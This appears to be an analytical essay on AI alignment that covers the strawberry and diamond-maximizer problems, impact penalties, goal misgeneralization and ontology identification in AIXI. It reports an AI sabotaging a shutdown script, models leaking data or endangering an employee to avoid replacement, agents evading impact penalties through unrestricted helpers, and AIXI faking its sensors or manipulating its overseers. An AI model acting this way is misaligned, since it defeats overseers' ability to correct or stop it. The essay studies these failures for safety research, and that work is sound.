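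Attainable utility preservation deals with some of this. Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli described it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it is not supposed to pursue. At each step they penalize it according to how much its action changes its ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty for action a in state s is:

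Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ is the score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so seizing resources incurs a large penalty. Even with randomly generated auxiliary goals, the penalty prevented many side effects in small grid worlds. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got good results with a single random goal in SafeLife, a set of larger environments with rules based on Conway's Game of Life.

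The strawberry task is hard for this method because equipment that can assemble living tissue cell by cell is useful for an enormous range of goals. Building it increases the AI's ability to achieve most of them, so the AI incurs a heavy penalty. If the designers reduce the penalty until the AI is willing to build the equipment, the AI may also become willing to build a fair amount that they don't want. Armstrong found a second weakness in 2020, much like the suspended broom's loophole. An agent can build a helper and then restrict its own abilities, so that its auxiliary scores hardly change while the helper acts without restriction.

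In later work on the idea, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) rewarded agents for keeping possible future tasks feasible. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) used a version of attainable utility preservation as one of five objectives in a strict order of priority, with deference to humans ahead of the task. Nayebi proved limits on how often such an agent would violate its safety conditions, provided that it had learned each objective to within a known error. It is still unclear whether anyone could know that error for an AI that is inventing biotechnology, so far from its training data.

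Developers of current agents rely mostly on instructions, limited permissions and monitoring, with mixed results. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Palisade Research, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) replied that the behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Clearer wording helps less with the strawberry task, because nobody has yet said exactly what "nothing else" rules out.

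### Is stopping a reasonable thing to ask?

A commenter under Soares's essay argued that even an aligned AI would fail the task, because an AI that cared about human life would not make two strawberries and then stand by. Roughly 155,000 people die every day, and the world may be drifting towards a disaster caused by another AI. If the commenter is right, an AI could be safe and still fail, so the task may demand more than humanity needs to survive the arrival of AGI.

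The objection is strong against treating the task as a general test of good values, but Soares had a narrower use in mind. He recommends giving humanity's first AGIs simple, limited goals that would end the period of acute danger, and leaving the larger questions to a process that can reliably work out what people value. That plan requires an AI that will do one difficult thing and stop, whatever else is wrong with the world. The participant who defended the task said it resembled the most promising of these limited goals in kind and difficulty. Researchers who hope instead to build an AI with broad human sympathies have less reason to want one that can stop while other problems remain.

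The same commenter doubted that training would ever produce an AI that stops after one success. They argued that training strengthens whatever habits of thought led to a good result, and that in a sophisticated system those habits grow into planning. The commenter expected the habits that led an AI to breed one puppy to become active again and lead it to plan another. The AI would also realize that it had to survive to breed the next one. The commenter also argued that nobody could raise a child whose main value in life was duplicating a strawberry. They thought it more useful to study how to make an AI that cares about dogs, because people already show that a learning process can produce a mind that does.

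The commenter offered this as an intuition, and today's agents are partial evidence against it. They usually finish a job, report back and stop, because their training consists largely of jobs that end. MIRI could still accept most of the objection. The commenter doubts the task on the grounds that ordinary training tends to produce minds that go on to the next puppy, but Soares would treat that tendency, if real, as a reason to doubt ordinary training.

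The comparison with raising a child also assumes more than the task requires. Soares asks for an AI that puts two strawberries on a plate and does nothing else, but he does not say that it must value only strawberries. One supporter of shard theory has pointed out that an AI would have almost no examples of people duplicating strawberries to learn from, but a great many of people following instructions and taking care not to disrupt things. The supporter would train an AI on those broader aims, then direct it, under human supervision, through the many research steps needed to make the strawberries. He or she regards this as general alignment applied to strawberries, not as a solution to the strawberry problem. The approach would satisfy Soares's wording, provided that the AI still followed its instructions when it knew far more biology than its supervisors.

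## The claim that aiming an AI is harder than choosing its aim

Yudkowsky and Soares use diamonds and strawberries to support a claim about where the difficulty of alignment lies. They think it is harder to make a very capable AI pursue any chosen goal than to decide which goal it should have. Neither of them sets the argument out in numbered steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Making diamonds, or putting two identical strawberries on a plate, raises no deep moral question.
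2. No known method would make a very capable AI reliably pursue either target.
3. So the complexity of human values cannot be the whole difficulty of alignment.
4. A method that worked for these targets would carry over to better ones.

The conclusion about complexity of value is modest, since it would hold even if human values accounted for nine-tenths of the work. The claim that aiming is the *harder* part also requires some estimate of how the work divides between aiming an AI and choosing its aim. The claim that a solution for diamonds would carry over to other goals matters because otherwise the solution would be useful only for making diamonds.

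An AI could fail the strawberry task partly because it lacks the human intuitions behind "nothing else", so the diamond task better fits the description "no deep moral question". This complicates the best-known estimate of how the work divides between aiming an AI and choosing its aim, because that estimate is about the strawberry task.

### Yudkowsky's estimate

In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky told Harris that getting two identical strawberries onto a plate without destroying the universe is "already 90% of the work, if not 99%". He contrasted narrow alignment, such as an AI that cures Alzheimer's disease without wrecking the rest of the world, with ambitious alignment, in which an AI does the right thing and brings about a happy intergalactic civilization. He estimated that most of the work is in the narrow kind. His 90% figure leaves ten times as much work for everything else as his 99%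 figure.

Yudkowsky based the figures on judgment and offered no calculation. His reason was that current ways of getting an AI to do anything at all did not seem to scale to general intelligence. He did not think the problem was impossible, and he thought a textbook from 60 years in the future might describe a fairly simple solution. He feared that finding it would take perhaps two years longer than building an AI without it, and that nobody would have those two years.

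Soares gave a similar figure in a 2023 discussion, where he put "picking something worth optimizing for" at less than 20 percent of the problem. He also regards that part as more technical than moral. He thinks designers don't need to write down what goodness is, because they could instead specify a process for working out what humans value.

### Why Soares expects training to fail

The argument depends mostly on the claim that no known method works, and Soares's main support for that claim is the sharp left turn. He expects that some team will eventually have an AI that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, without specific training for its most impressive feats. He predicts that its alignment will not generalize along with its abilities. The AI need not rewrite its own code for this to happen, since humans outstripped chimpanzees without understanding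 or controlling their own brains.

Soares's central comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes with drives such as hunger and sexual desire because those drives usually led to survival and offspring. The apes could not reason about genetic fitness. When humans became able to, they kept the old drives and invented birth control. Soares expects that an AI that has learned to build diamond-like things in many training environments will similarly, by default, do something else once it can do far more than its training covered.

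Soares distinguishes a capable mind's abilities from its goal, which he calls a "free parameter." In the formula for expected utility, P stands for what the agent believes and U for what it wants. An agent whose probabilities are wrong will make bad predictions and keep encountering evidence of its errors, so agents trained in very different environments learn many of the same lessons about how to think accurately. Such evidence doesn't reveal errors in U, because an agent that wants paperclips is surprised no more often than one that wants diamonds. Soares adds that as an AI becomes more skilled, some of the restraints its trainers impose come under pressure, because a good planner will notice that shutdown interferes with almost any goal.

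An obvious reply is that training itself corrects the AI's goals. Soares attributes a version of this reply to an imagined Vivek Hebbar, based on a conversation with the real one. Every update in training would teach the AI a little about how to get things done and a little about what to get done. If the trainers scored outcomes correctly, they could continue until the AI was both capable and aligned. Soares answers that many gains in ability will not come from those updates. Modern humans owe much of their power to culture and textbooks, which developed without any change in human genes. An AI that learned in a similar way could become far more capable while its trainers had no further influence on its goals.

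Even if training produces all of an AI's abilities, it can leave its goal undetermined, because two goals can lead to identical behaviour in every situation the trainers use and to different behaviour elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves that training under it may produce an agent that keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a different goal, an outcome usually called goal misgeneralization. The proof shows only that this failure can happen, whereas Soares predicts that it will.

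Readers of Soares's essay raised several objections to the comparison with evolution. One pointed out that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between training an AI and evolving an ape, so the comparison can't rule out a proposal without an examination of those differences. Soares accepts that human trainers, who can foresee the problem, have a better chance than natural selection did. A second reader questioned whether evolution had a target. Biologists usually measure a genotype's fitness relative to others in its population, the standard shifts as the population changes, and average fitness does not always rise. Another noted that genes build a brain, which then learns its values over a lifetime, so a trained AI may be more like a growing child than like the species.

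The comparison refutes the view that successful optimization for X guarantees a mind that wants X. It is much weaker evidence that such optimization "predictably" fails to produce one, since it is a single case and the optimizer had no foresight.

### Which target is easiest?

In 2022, Soares and Turner both ranked possible targets by difficulty, but they disagreed about what makes a target hard. Turner gave his ranking in a comment on Soares's essay, and in a later reply he doubted that an AI would stop after breeding one puppy.

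| Target | Soares | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that makes many dogs | Not ranked | Easiest |
| An AI that makes many diamonds | Not ranked separately | Probably a little harder than dogs |
| Diamond maximizer | Easier than strawberries or truthfulness | Harder than dogs or many diamonds |
| An AI that answers truthfully | Much harder than a diamond maximizer | Not ranked |
| Strawberry task | Harder than a diamond maximizer | Far harder than dogs |

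Soares ranks the diamond task as easier than the strawberry task because a diamond maximizer does not have to be corrigible and because the concept of diamond is simpler. Truthfulness ranks as much harder than diamonds because its definition depends on the operators' minds. Designers would have to settle what the operators believe, which ways of translating the AI's unfamiliar concepts into human ones count as manipulation, and what the AI can leave out and still be honest.

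Turner ranks dogs first even though they are much more complicated than diamonds and nobody could define a dog by listing chemical bonds. He does so because people already care about dogs, which proves that some learning process can produce a mind that does. He conceded that he had not explained the rest of his ranking.

A participant in a later discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* suggested that the relevant measure is how complex a goal is *given* everything the AI's world model already contains. This measure, which helps to explain the disagreement, is written K(g | W), the length of the shortest description of goal g for someone who already has world model W. If W contains a million ready-made concepts, all equally easy to refer to, picking out any one of them takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. "Dog" and "diamond" then take the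 same number of bits to specify, however different their physical definitions are.

But "things that look like diamond to the camera" and "whatever my trainers reward" might each take 20 bits to specify too. A goal that takes few bits to specify is easy to state, but training won't necessarily select it. Soares similarly argues that aiming an AI at a simpler goal may be easier, but that this doesn't show what the AI will be aiming at after its abilities have grown rapidly.

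Turner's example of people who love dogs shows that a mind can come to care about something complicated, but not that trainers could choose that thing in advance. No one set out to make people love dogs, and people who love them seldom try to fill the future with as many as possible.

### Whether a method would carry over

Soares thinks that anyone who could build a predictable diamond maximizer would know how to direct a capable AI at any one thing. Whether that is true depends on the method used. If the method relied on checking the AI's products with laboratory instruments that recognize diamond, it would help little with truthfulness, which no instrument can recognize. A method that let designers find any concept in an AI's world model and make it the AI's goal would carry over well to other targets. Even then, Soares's ranking implies that a target like truthfulness would need a lot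 of further work.

The argument also needs a claim in the opposite direction, that people who can't align an AI to the strawberry task can't align one to a better goal either. Turner denies this because he seriously doubts that alignment is about equally difficult for all reasonable objectives. He would therefore infer little from failure at the strawberry task about the difficulty of building an AI that cares about dogs or people.

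Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher associated with MIRI, has a similar doubt for a different reason. She accepts that alignment generalizes less well than abilities do, but she thinks the example of evolution makes the problem look worse than it is. Evolution selects a creature's whole pattern of behaviour at once, while a model-based AI can learn a world model and a goal separately and then work out a plan from both. The plan is the easiest part, because the AI can test it inside the world model in as many imagined situations as its computing power allows. The goal is harder, because what people want is complex and the evidence about it may contain systematic errors.

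MIRI responds to that difficulty by picking a narrow task and adding corrigibility. Kosoy, the reader of Soares's essay who called corrigibility ill-defined, would instead have the AI learn its user's preferences. The AI would need a general way to infer goals from behaviour that attributes goals to a person but not to a rock. It would also have to distinguish the user from everything else in the world, and it must not change the user so that the preferences it infers are more convenient. Kosoy proposes treating the user as a program running in the universe and letting the AI learn only from what that program did in the past, which no later action can alter.

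If she is right that this path is easier than MIRI's, a target's narrowness is a poor guide to when researchers should attempt it, because the corrigibility that makes a narrow target safe may be harder to achieve than the moral complexity that the target avoids. Her own programme was unfinished, however, and she still had to show, among other things, that an AI of this kind would reject false hypotheses in which some powerful being is simulating its world.

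### The debate over language models

Large language models provided a new test of this argument, because they understand ordinary requests and moral questions much better than many people had expected so early. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI should therefore consider alignment easier than it had thought.

Barnett was writing about the value identification problem, the problem of producing an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. He did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AIs to misunderstand human values, or that OpenAI's GPT-4 cared about them. An AI that merely understood human values might not help produce such a function, since it could lie about them or say nothing. But GPT-4 gave moral judgments in plain text, and Barnett thought they were nearly as good as an average person's. He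 expected that developers would soon be able to ask such a model about any outcome and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". As evidence that MIRI had once considered this problem hard, he cited Soares's talk about the enchanted broom, in which Soares traced the flood partly to the broom's objective leaving out things Mickey cared about.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He thought the difficulty lay in shaping what an AI prefers rather than in giving it accurate beliefs, which was easy in theory. In the replies to Barnett's post, he also explained that he had talked so much about the complexity of wishes because getting anything at all into an AI's preferences is unreliable, and it becomes less reliable and more dangerous as the amount of information required grows.

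Another participant restated Barnett's answer in terms of that amount. If a language model already contains roughly the right values, a program needs only a short instruction to call the model and ask it what is good. Barnett agreed that this was a fair summary. A critic replied that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picks up is also short, and nobody thinks it solves any part of alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger knows nothing of the AI's situation and thinks more slowly than it does, whereas a language model built into the AI could share its world model and follow its reasoning. They were right about the practical difference, but neither arrangement explains why a very capable AI would act on the answers it received.

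Soares also argued that knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labour is far from knowing what a powerful optimizer should maximize. Such an optimizer could search for outcomes that people would rate highly but that were bad. Barnett asked him to name something humans can do that models would not be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on data through 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to propose indirect approaches, such as having the machine work out what people would want after much more reflection, though he considered this only a loose test of the relevant ability.

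Barnett's argument, even if entirely correct, does not refute the claim that aiming is harder. Suppose aiming was once 80 units of work and choosing the aim 20, and language models have cut the 20 to 5. The total has fallen from 100 to 85, so alignment has become easier, as Barnett says, but aiming now makes up 94 percent of the remaining work. Language models would weaken the claim only if they also made aiming easier. One participant suggested they might, because developers often start from a trained language model when they build the reward model that scores an AI's behaviour. The language model's information about human values can then enter the training signal.

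A year later, Barnett restated his case in terms of how AI systems behave. He recalled that around 2015 people worried that an AI would pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, and he said that language models instead usually do what the user meant. This version bears directly on whether any known method can aim an AI. Critics objected that a model may imitate helpfulness without wanting anything. Defenders of the models asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not share them.

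Vojta Kovarik, who broadly shared MIRI's reading, granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but said that the problem had always been to make *powerful* AIs care *robustly*. Such AIs must care about nothing else, generalize correctly, and hold up under much stronger optimization. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could, without filtering inputs or outputs, make language models that no user could talk out of their restrictions. These are claims about behaviour, and researchers can test at least some of them.

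### Do trained objectives hold in new situations?

Two experiments from 2026 are relevant to the claim that no known method can make an AI reliably pursue a chosen target. Both used models much less capable than the best models of that year.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model on identical conversations expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences might reflect a liking for affordable things or for American ones. Before this training, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture. By explaining the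 preferences first, the trainers determined which goal each copy learned from the same conversations.

The same researchers then tried the method on a more serious problem. They trained models on documents discussing a set of principles, including how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and then on short conversations that followed those principles. They tested the models in a situation unlike any in the training conversations. Each model acted as a company's email agent, discovered that the company might replace it, and had a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

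| Model | Harmful actions, start | After conversations with written-out reasoning | After documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

A chosen objective can thus survive a fairly large change of setting, which counts against a strong reading of "no known method". However, when the document contained rules without reasons, one model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful acts in 20 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent when the reasons were added. Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents when it was trained on enough conversations with reasoning.

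Other tests have been less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a trial with a different set of documents, about aligned and misaligned AIs. The documents' effects tended to disappear after further training in reasoning, and did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. An earlier study, cited in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to a misaligned model. The model then behaved well in conversation but not when carrying out tasks as an agent.

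Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked what else changes when developers train a model on a single value. They drew 66 values from the document that Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models. They then trained separate copies of four base models, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 49 of those values one at a time. To test each copy, they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is the model's score on some value before training and a′ its score afterwards, the effect on that value is:

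G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half of the remaining gap, so G would be 0.5. A model that stopped following the value altogether would have a G of −1.

Training on a value consistently made the models follow that value more. It also shifted untrained values, and the wording of the values was almost no help in predicting which ones. The similarity of two values' descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects, where 1 means perfect agreement in order and 0 means no correlation. A comparison based on the model's internal activity as it applied each value did better, at 0.45, though the best possible score for a method of this kind was about 0.89. Similarly, training an AI to value diamonds might succeed but also change the AI in ways that nobody could have predicted from the word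 "diamond". Such changes would matter more in the strawberry task, because any added goal gives the AI a reason to keep acting after the strawberries are on the plate.

Neither experiment tests the sharp left turn, since neither model suddenly became much more capable than its trainers. Soares had also discounted such good results in advance, because he expected AIs to score better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security. He noted that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that a smarter chimpanzee would be no more willing to give up its hunger for the sake of genetic fitness. He admitted that this makes his view inconveniently hard to overturn, because people who doubt it now may go on doubting until it is too late. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing AIs pass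 certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might too. He did not specify the thresholds and said only that he hoped to recognize them when he saw them.

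## Finding diamonds inside an AI's model of the world

An AI's goal has to connect to something in its world model, whether the goal comes from training or from a programmer. Ontology identification is the problem of connecting a goal to the right things in a world model whose form is unknown in advance or may change. The designers of a diamond maximizer have a precise rule for counting diamond, but they still have to apply it to whatever the AI uses to represent the world.

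Arbital traces the difficulty to two gaps in the designers' knowledge. One is the *unknown substrate* gap: they may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. They can define a carbon atom by the six protons in its nucleus, but then they need to say what a proton is. If they say it is made of quarks, the quarks may be made of something undiscovered. Chemists established that diamond is carbon in the eighteenth century, long before anyone had heard of a proton, so it seems that none of this should matter. But nobody has turned that intuition into a rule that an AI could follow.

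Designers may know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the AI's model. This is the *unknown representation* gap. Similarly, a traveller reading a map in an unfamiliar script knows what a hospital is but not which symbol marks one.

Either gap can occur without the other. The designers of a modern neural network know enough physics to define diamond, but when they look inside the network they see only a vast collection of numbers adjusted by training. A programmer who wrote a world model by hand in 1900 would have known exactly where it represented carbon atoms, but would have been wrong about what atoms are. Arbital's two main examples roughly match these cases, although both involve imaginary agents with enormous computing power.

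### How AIXI works

AIXI is an idealized agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable hypothesis about its inputs and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Arbital's *AIXI* compares the agent to the perfect rolling sphere in a physics exercise, an unrealistic case that students must understand before they can handle harder ones.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) sets out a model in which an agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an output, such as a command to a robot arm, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent tries to collect as much total reward as it can, and it starts out knowing nothing about the environment except that a computer program could generate the environment's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* describes a learner of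 this kind facing a black-box computer and guessing the program inside from the computer's answers.

AIXI considers every program that the box could contain. It gives a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long a starting weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(q), so a 100-bit program begins with about a million times the weight of a 120-bit one. As inputs arrive, AIXI discards every program that would have produced different ones. It then looks for the policy, a complete rule for responding to inputs, with the highest value:

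V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(p, q)

The sum runs over the programs q that fit everything the agent has seen. R(p, q) is the total future reward that policy p would collect if q were the true environment. AIXI takes the best policy's first action, receives the next input and repeats the calculation.

No computer, however large, could run AIXI, because the calculation never finishes. AIXI-tl is a version that a finite but impossibly large computer could run. Arbital describes it as AIXI restricted to programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t. Hutter's own construction is more roundabout and runs every policy of up to l bits for up to t steps per turn. Each policy outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXI-tl considers only policies for which it has found a proof, of limited length, that they never overestimate their reward. It then takes the action of the policy with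 the highest estimate. The computing time per turn grows roughly as t × 2^l. With l at 1,000 bits, that is about 10³⁰¹ times t.

The agent searches through different things in the two descriptions, but in both it compares actions by their expected reward. A designer who wants diamonds would have to replace that reward with something else.

### Why neither version can look for diamonds

The obvious change is to replace R(p, q) with D(p, q), the amount of diamond that would exist if the agent followed policy p in environment q. However, nobody knows how to compute D.

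Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes, each with a private work tape that the other cannot read. The designer chooses the format of the reward, which appears on a shared tape, but nobody chooses how a program represents diamonds on its private tape, if it represents them at all. With enough computing power, AIXI could simulate the program and record every mark on that private tape, but there is no general rule for identifying which marks stand for carbon atoms.

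Suppose AIXI's only sensor is a webcam. The designers know that each program's output predicts the bits the webcam will send, but they don't know what the program's intermediate steps represent. One program might keep a list of atoms and their coordinates. Another might describe waves, and a third might contain statistical regularities in how light behaves and no atoms at all. All three could predict the webcam's output equally well, but a function written to count atoms in the list would return nonsense if applied to the waves.

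Arbital describes a stranger case, in which a program could predict the webcam by simulating a large universe where a superintelligent civilization evolves, and then giving that civilization a reason to predict the next bit. To extract the amount of diamond in AIXI's surroundings, a function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, interpret its thoughts, and pick out a concept that resembles diamond. Even then, it would succeed only if the civilization had worked out how much diamond there was. AIXI's hypotheses include programs like this because a hypothesis only has to produce predictions.

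More computing power does not help, and Hutter himself gives driving a car as another task that someone would first have to define.

Designers can score AIXI on its sensor data, for example by rewarding it whenever its webcam shows a diamond. But Arbital expects AIXI to respond by building a device that seizes the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. A photograph and a real stone can produce identical pixels, and the formula contains nothing else that could distinguish them. Adding a balance and an X-ray machine would only give the agent more readings to fake. The designers might instead have a human inspector give the reward, but Hutter warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent may increase its reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human teachers.

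### AIXI-atomic

AIXI-atomic avoids the opaque programs by allowing only hypotheses that its designers can read. In Arbital's example, the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them, roughly as in 1900. Every hypothesis their agent can consider describes a huge collection of classical atoms that obey pre-nuclear physics. The agent stores each atom as a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. Since every hypothesis uses the same format, the count works on all of them.

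Arbital makes two assumptions in the programmers' favour to keep the example going. The first is that the simulated physics includes whatever ad hoc rules it needs to match everything the programmers have observed. Classical physics alone gets even some familiar facts wrong, and predicts for instance that a hot oven should give off unlimited energy as ultraviolet light. The second assumption is that the agent runs on an indestructible hypercomputer and can translate the simulated light that reaches its webcam into webcam data.

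On each turn, the agent then does the following:

1. It considers all the atomic universes that fit within its limits on length and running time, and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability.
2. It works out what the webcam would have shown in each universe and adjusts the probabilities to fit what the webcam did show.
3. For each possible action, it runs each universe forward and counts the diamond up to a fixed time horizon. It assumes that it will keep learning, and keep choosing by the same method, along the way.
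4. It averages the counts by probability and takes the action with the highest average.

If the universe consisted of classical atoms, this agent should make diamonds. Its designers would have solved both parts of the problem, because they would know what carbon is and where the agent's model represents it.

### The giant computer made of atoms

Our universe consists of quantum fields and nuclei, so the agent will eventually see something that its models of simple atomic universes do not predict. For example, it might point its webcam at a Geiger counter beside a lump of uranium. If atoms were permanent and indivisible, no uranium atom would decay and make the counter click.

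A physicist would respond by replacing the atomic theory. AIXI-atomic cannot do this, because none of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe. It has to find a universe of classical atoms that would produce the same webcam images. It could keep its simple physics and add a separate exception for every surprising result, but each exception makes the hypothesis longer and therefore less probable.

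Classical atoms can form gears and switches, and enough of these can make a general-purpose computer. The agent can therefore consider a shorter hypothesis, in which an enormous computer made of atoms, somewhere in an atomic universe, simulates quantum physics and controls the images from the agent's webcam.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that listing each surprising result as a separate exception takes 100 bits, and describing the computer and its quantum software takes a million bits. After 10,000 surprising results, the two hypotheses are equally long. After one more, the computer hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, which makes it about 10³⁰ times more probable. The computer would have to be enormous, since fully describing even 300 interacting particles with two states each can require about 10⁹⁰ numbers. But the agent penalizes a hypothesis for the length of its description, not for the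 size of the universe it describes. If the agent's limit on running time is high enough, the giant computer becomes its best explanation.

The utility function still counts type-6 objects bonded to four others. In the agent's new picture, a diamond on a table in our world is a pattern in the giant computer's memory, not a type-6 object, so real diamonds score nothing. The agent instead tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation, where the computer is.

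Arbital says only that it is not obvious what behaviour this would produce. Suppose, for example, that in the leading hypothesis the computer stores a 1 as a carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms and a 0 as a carbon atom without those bonds. The agent would then try to fill the computer's memory with ones. In our world, that might mean arranging matter in a pattern that looked meaningless to everyone else, and it might not involve any diamond.

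### How an improbable world can decide every choice

Better hypotheses alone are not enough to avoid this failure, even though it looks like a mistake about physics. A second illustration, again with invented numbers, shows why.

Suppose a more open-minded agent accepts that it probably lives in a quark universe and gives that a probability of 0.999999. The remaining 0.000001 goes to an atomic universe with a giant computer in it. The agent still has the old utility function, which recognizes only indivisible carbon atoms. It finds none in the quark universe, whatever the agent does, so it gives every outcome there the same score, which we can set at 100. The agent is choosing between two actions:

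| Action | Real diamond produced | Score, quark universe | Score, atomic universe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build diamond factories | A billion tonnes | 100 | 2 | 99.999902 |
| Flash a lamp in a strange pattern | None | 100 | 3 | 99.999903 |

The agent flashes the lamp. The quark universe contributes 99.9999 to both totals, so the choice depends entirely on the hypothesis that the agent gives one chance in a million.

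AIXI-atomic gives quark universes no probability at all. Its expected utilities would be 2 for the factories and 3 for the lamp, so it would flash the lamp too. The match holds for any set of actions. If the atomic universe has probability ε and gives action a the score A(a), and the quark universe gives every action the score c, then:

EU(a) = (1 − ε) × c + ε × A(a)

Adding the same amount to every action's total and multiplying every A(a) by the same positive number doesn't change which action ranks highest. The open-minded agent therefore chooses the same action whether ε is one in a million or one in a trillion. It would behave differently only if ε were exactly zero, and then it would have no preference between its actions.

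An agent that rules out quark universes therefore behaves the same as one that is indifferent to what happens in them. This is why Arbital calls it an exact metaphor to say that AIXI-atomic cares only about diamonds made of *fundamental* carbon. It also means that designers could correct all of the agent's physics and see no improvement unless they also repaired the goal.

The illustration assumes that the old utility function matches nothing in the new model, but it might match the wrong thing. If the new model used type number 6 for some kind of quark, the scores in the quark universe would no longer be constant. Even a difference of 0.001 between the two actions' scores there would count about a thousand times as much as the difference favoring the lamp in the atomic universe, because the quark universe has almost all the probability. The agent would then maximize some arrangement of quarks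 because of a coincidence in numbering.

Arbital suggests that people sometimes go through something similar. Evolution gave humans a built-in way of representing other people, along with desires attached to that representation. When someone pictures a friend as a cloud of atoms, those desires do not attach to the picture, and the person may conclude that love has no place in a universe of atoms. On this view, people despair because they cannot find what they value in the new description, even though the friend is still there. This account of human psychology is speculative, but it shows how an agent could understand physics correctly and yet stop caring about things that still exist.

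### Utility rebinding

Most people still care about their friends after learning that people are made of atoms. Similarly, jewellers kept valuing the same gemstones after physicists discovered the atomic nucleus in 1911 and the neutron in 1932, and proposed quarks in 1964.

Utility rebinding means restating a goal in the terms of a new ontology that has replaced the old one. A sensible diamond maximizer that discovered nuclear physics would decide that what it had called a carbon atom was really a nucleus with six protons and its surrounding electrons, and that a bond was really a pair of shared electrons. It would then keep making diamond under the new description. Arbital calls this common sense but doesn't offer even a tentative formula for it.

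Part of the difficulty is that the old goal does not specify what to preserve. A jeweller's idea of diamond referred to certain hard, clear stones and whatever they turned out to consist of, without making any claim about fundamental physics. AIXI-atomic's goal refers to type-6 objects. The programmers meant type 6 to stand for the black material in pencils and the clear material in rings, but they did not put that meaning into the agent.

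Even when old and new terms match well, some details remain undecided. In the atomic model, a bond is either present or absent, but in quantum mechanics atoms can share electrons to varying degrees, so the agent would need a cut-off for what counts as a bond, which its old goal didn't include.

Programmers today could avoid this particular failure by writing the utility function in terms of quantum fields. But physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and they may yet find something more fundamental. Arbital therefore recommends designs that do not require the programmers to know the final laws of physics. If a design does require that, and would fail catastrophically if the programmers were wrong, they should at least state clearly that the AI's safety depends on this assumption.

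### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

New physics can also divide a category that looked uniform. Nearly all carbon nuclei have six or seven neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon and can take its place in a crystal, but it is heavier and radioactive. An agent whose model began with only "carbon" would have to decide whether carbon-14 counted.

Yudkowsky's formal definition settles this by allowing any number of neutrons. He could include that clause because he knew neutrons existed. A programmer in 1900 could not have written it, and any programmer today may be leaving out a similar clause about something nobody has discovered yet.

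Carbon-14 is so rare that the answer would hardly affect the total. But the same decision about carbon-13, which is stable and makes up about 1.1 percent of natural carbon, could change what the agent does, even though it seems to be about terminology. Suppose the agent decides that only carbon-12 is real carbon. An atom then scores only if it and all four of its neighbours are carbon-12, which is true of about 0.989⁵, or 94.6 percent, of the atoms in a natural diamond. The agent would gain more than 5 percent per atom by removing the carbon-13 before making its crystals, so it might build isotope-separation plants across its territory.

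Arbital compares the carbon-14 question to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning whether we should care about it as we care about people. Most people form their idea of a person from whole human beings, but neuroscientists describe minds as collections of parts, such as brain regions and abilities like planning, empathy and language. Chimpanzees have some of these parts but not others. For example, they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and lack recursive language, in which speakers nest phrases inside other phrases. Even if scientists knew all these facts and agreed on them, we could not work out from the facts alone how much a chimpanzee matters.

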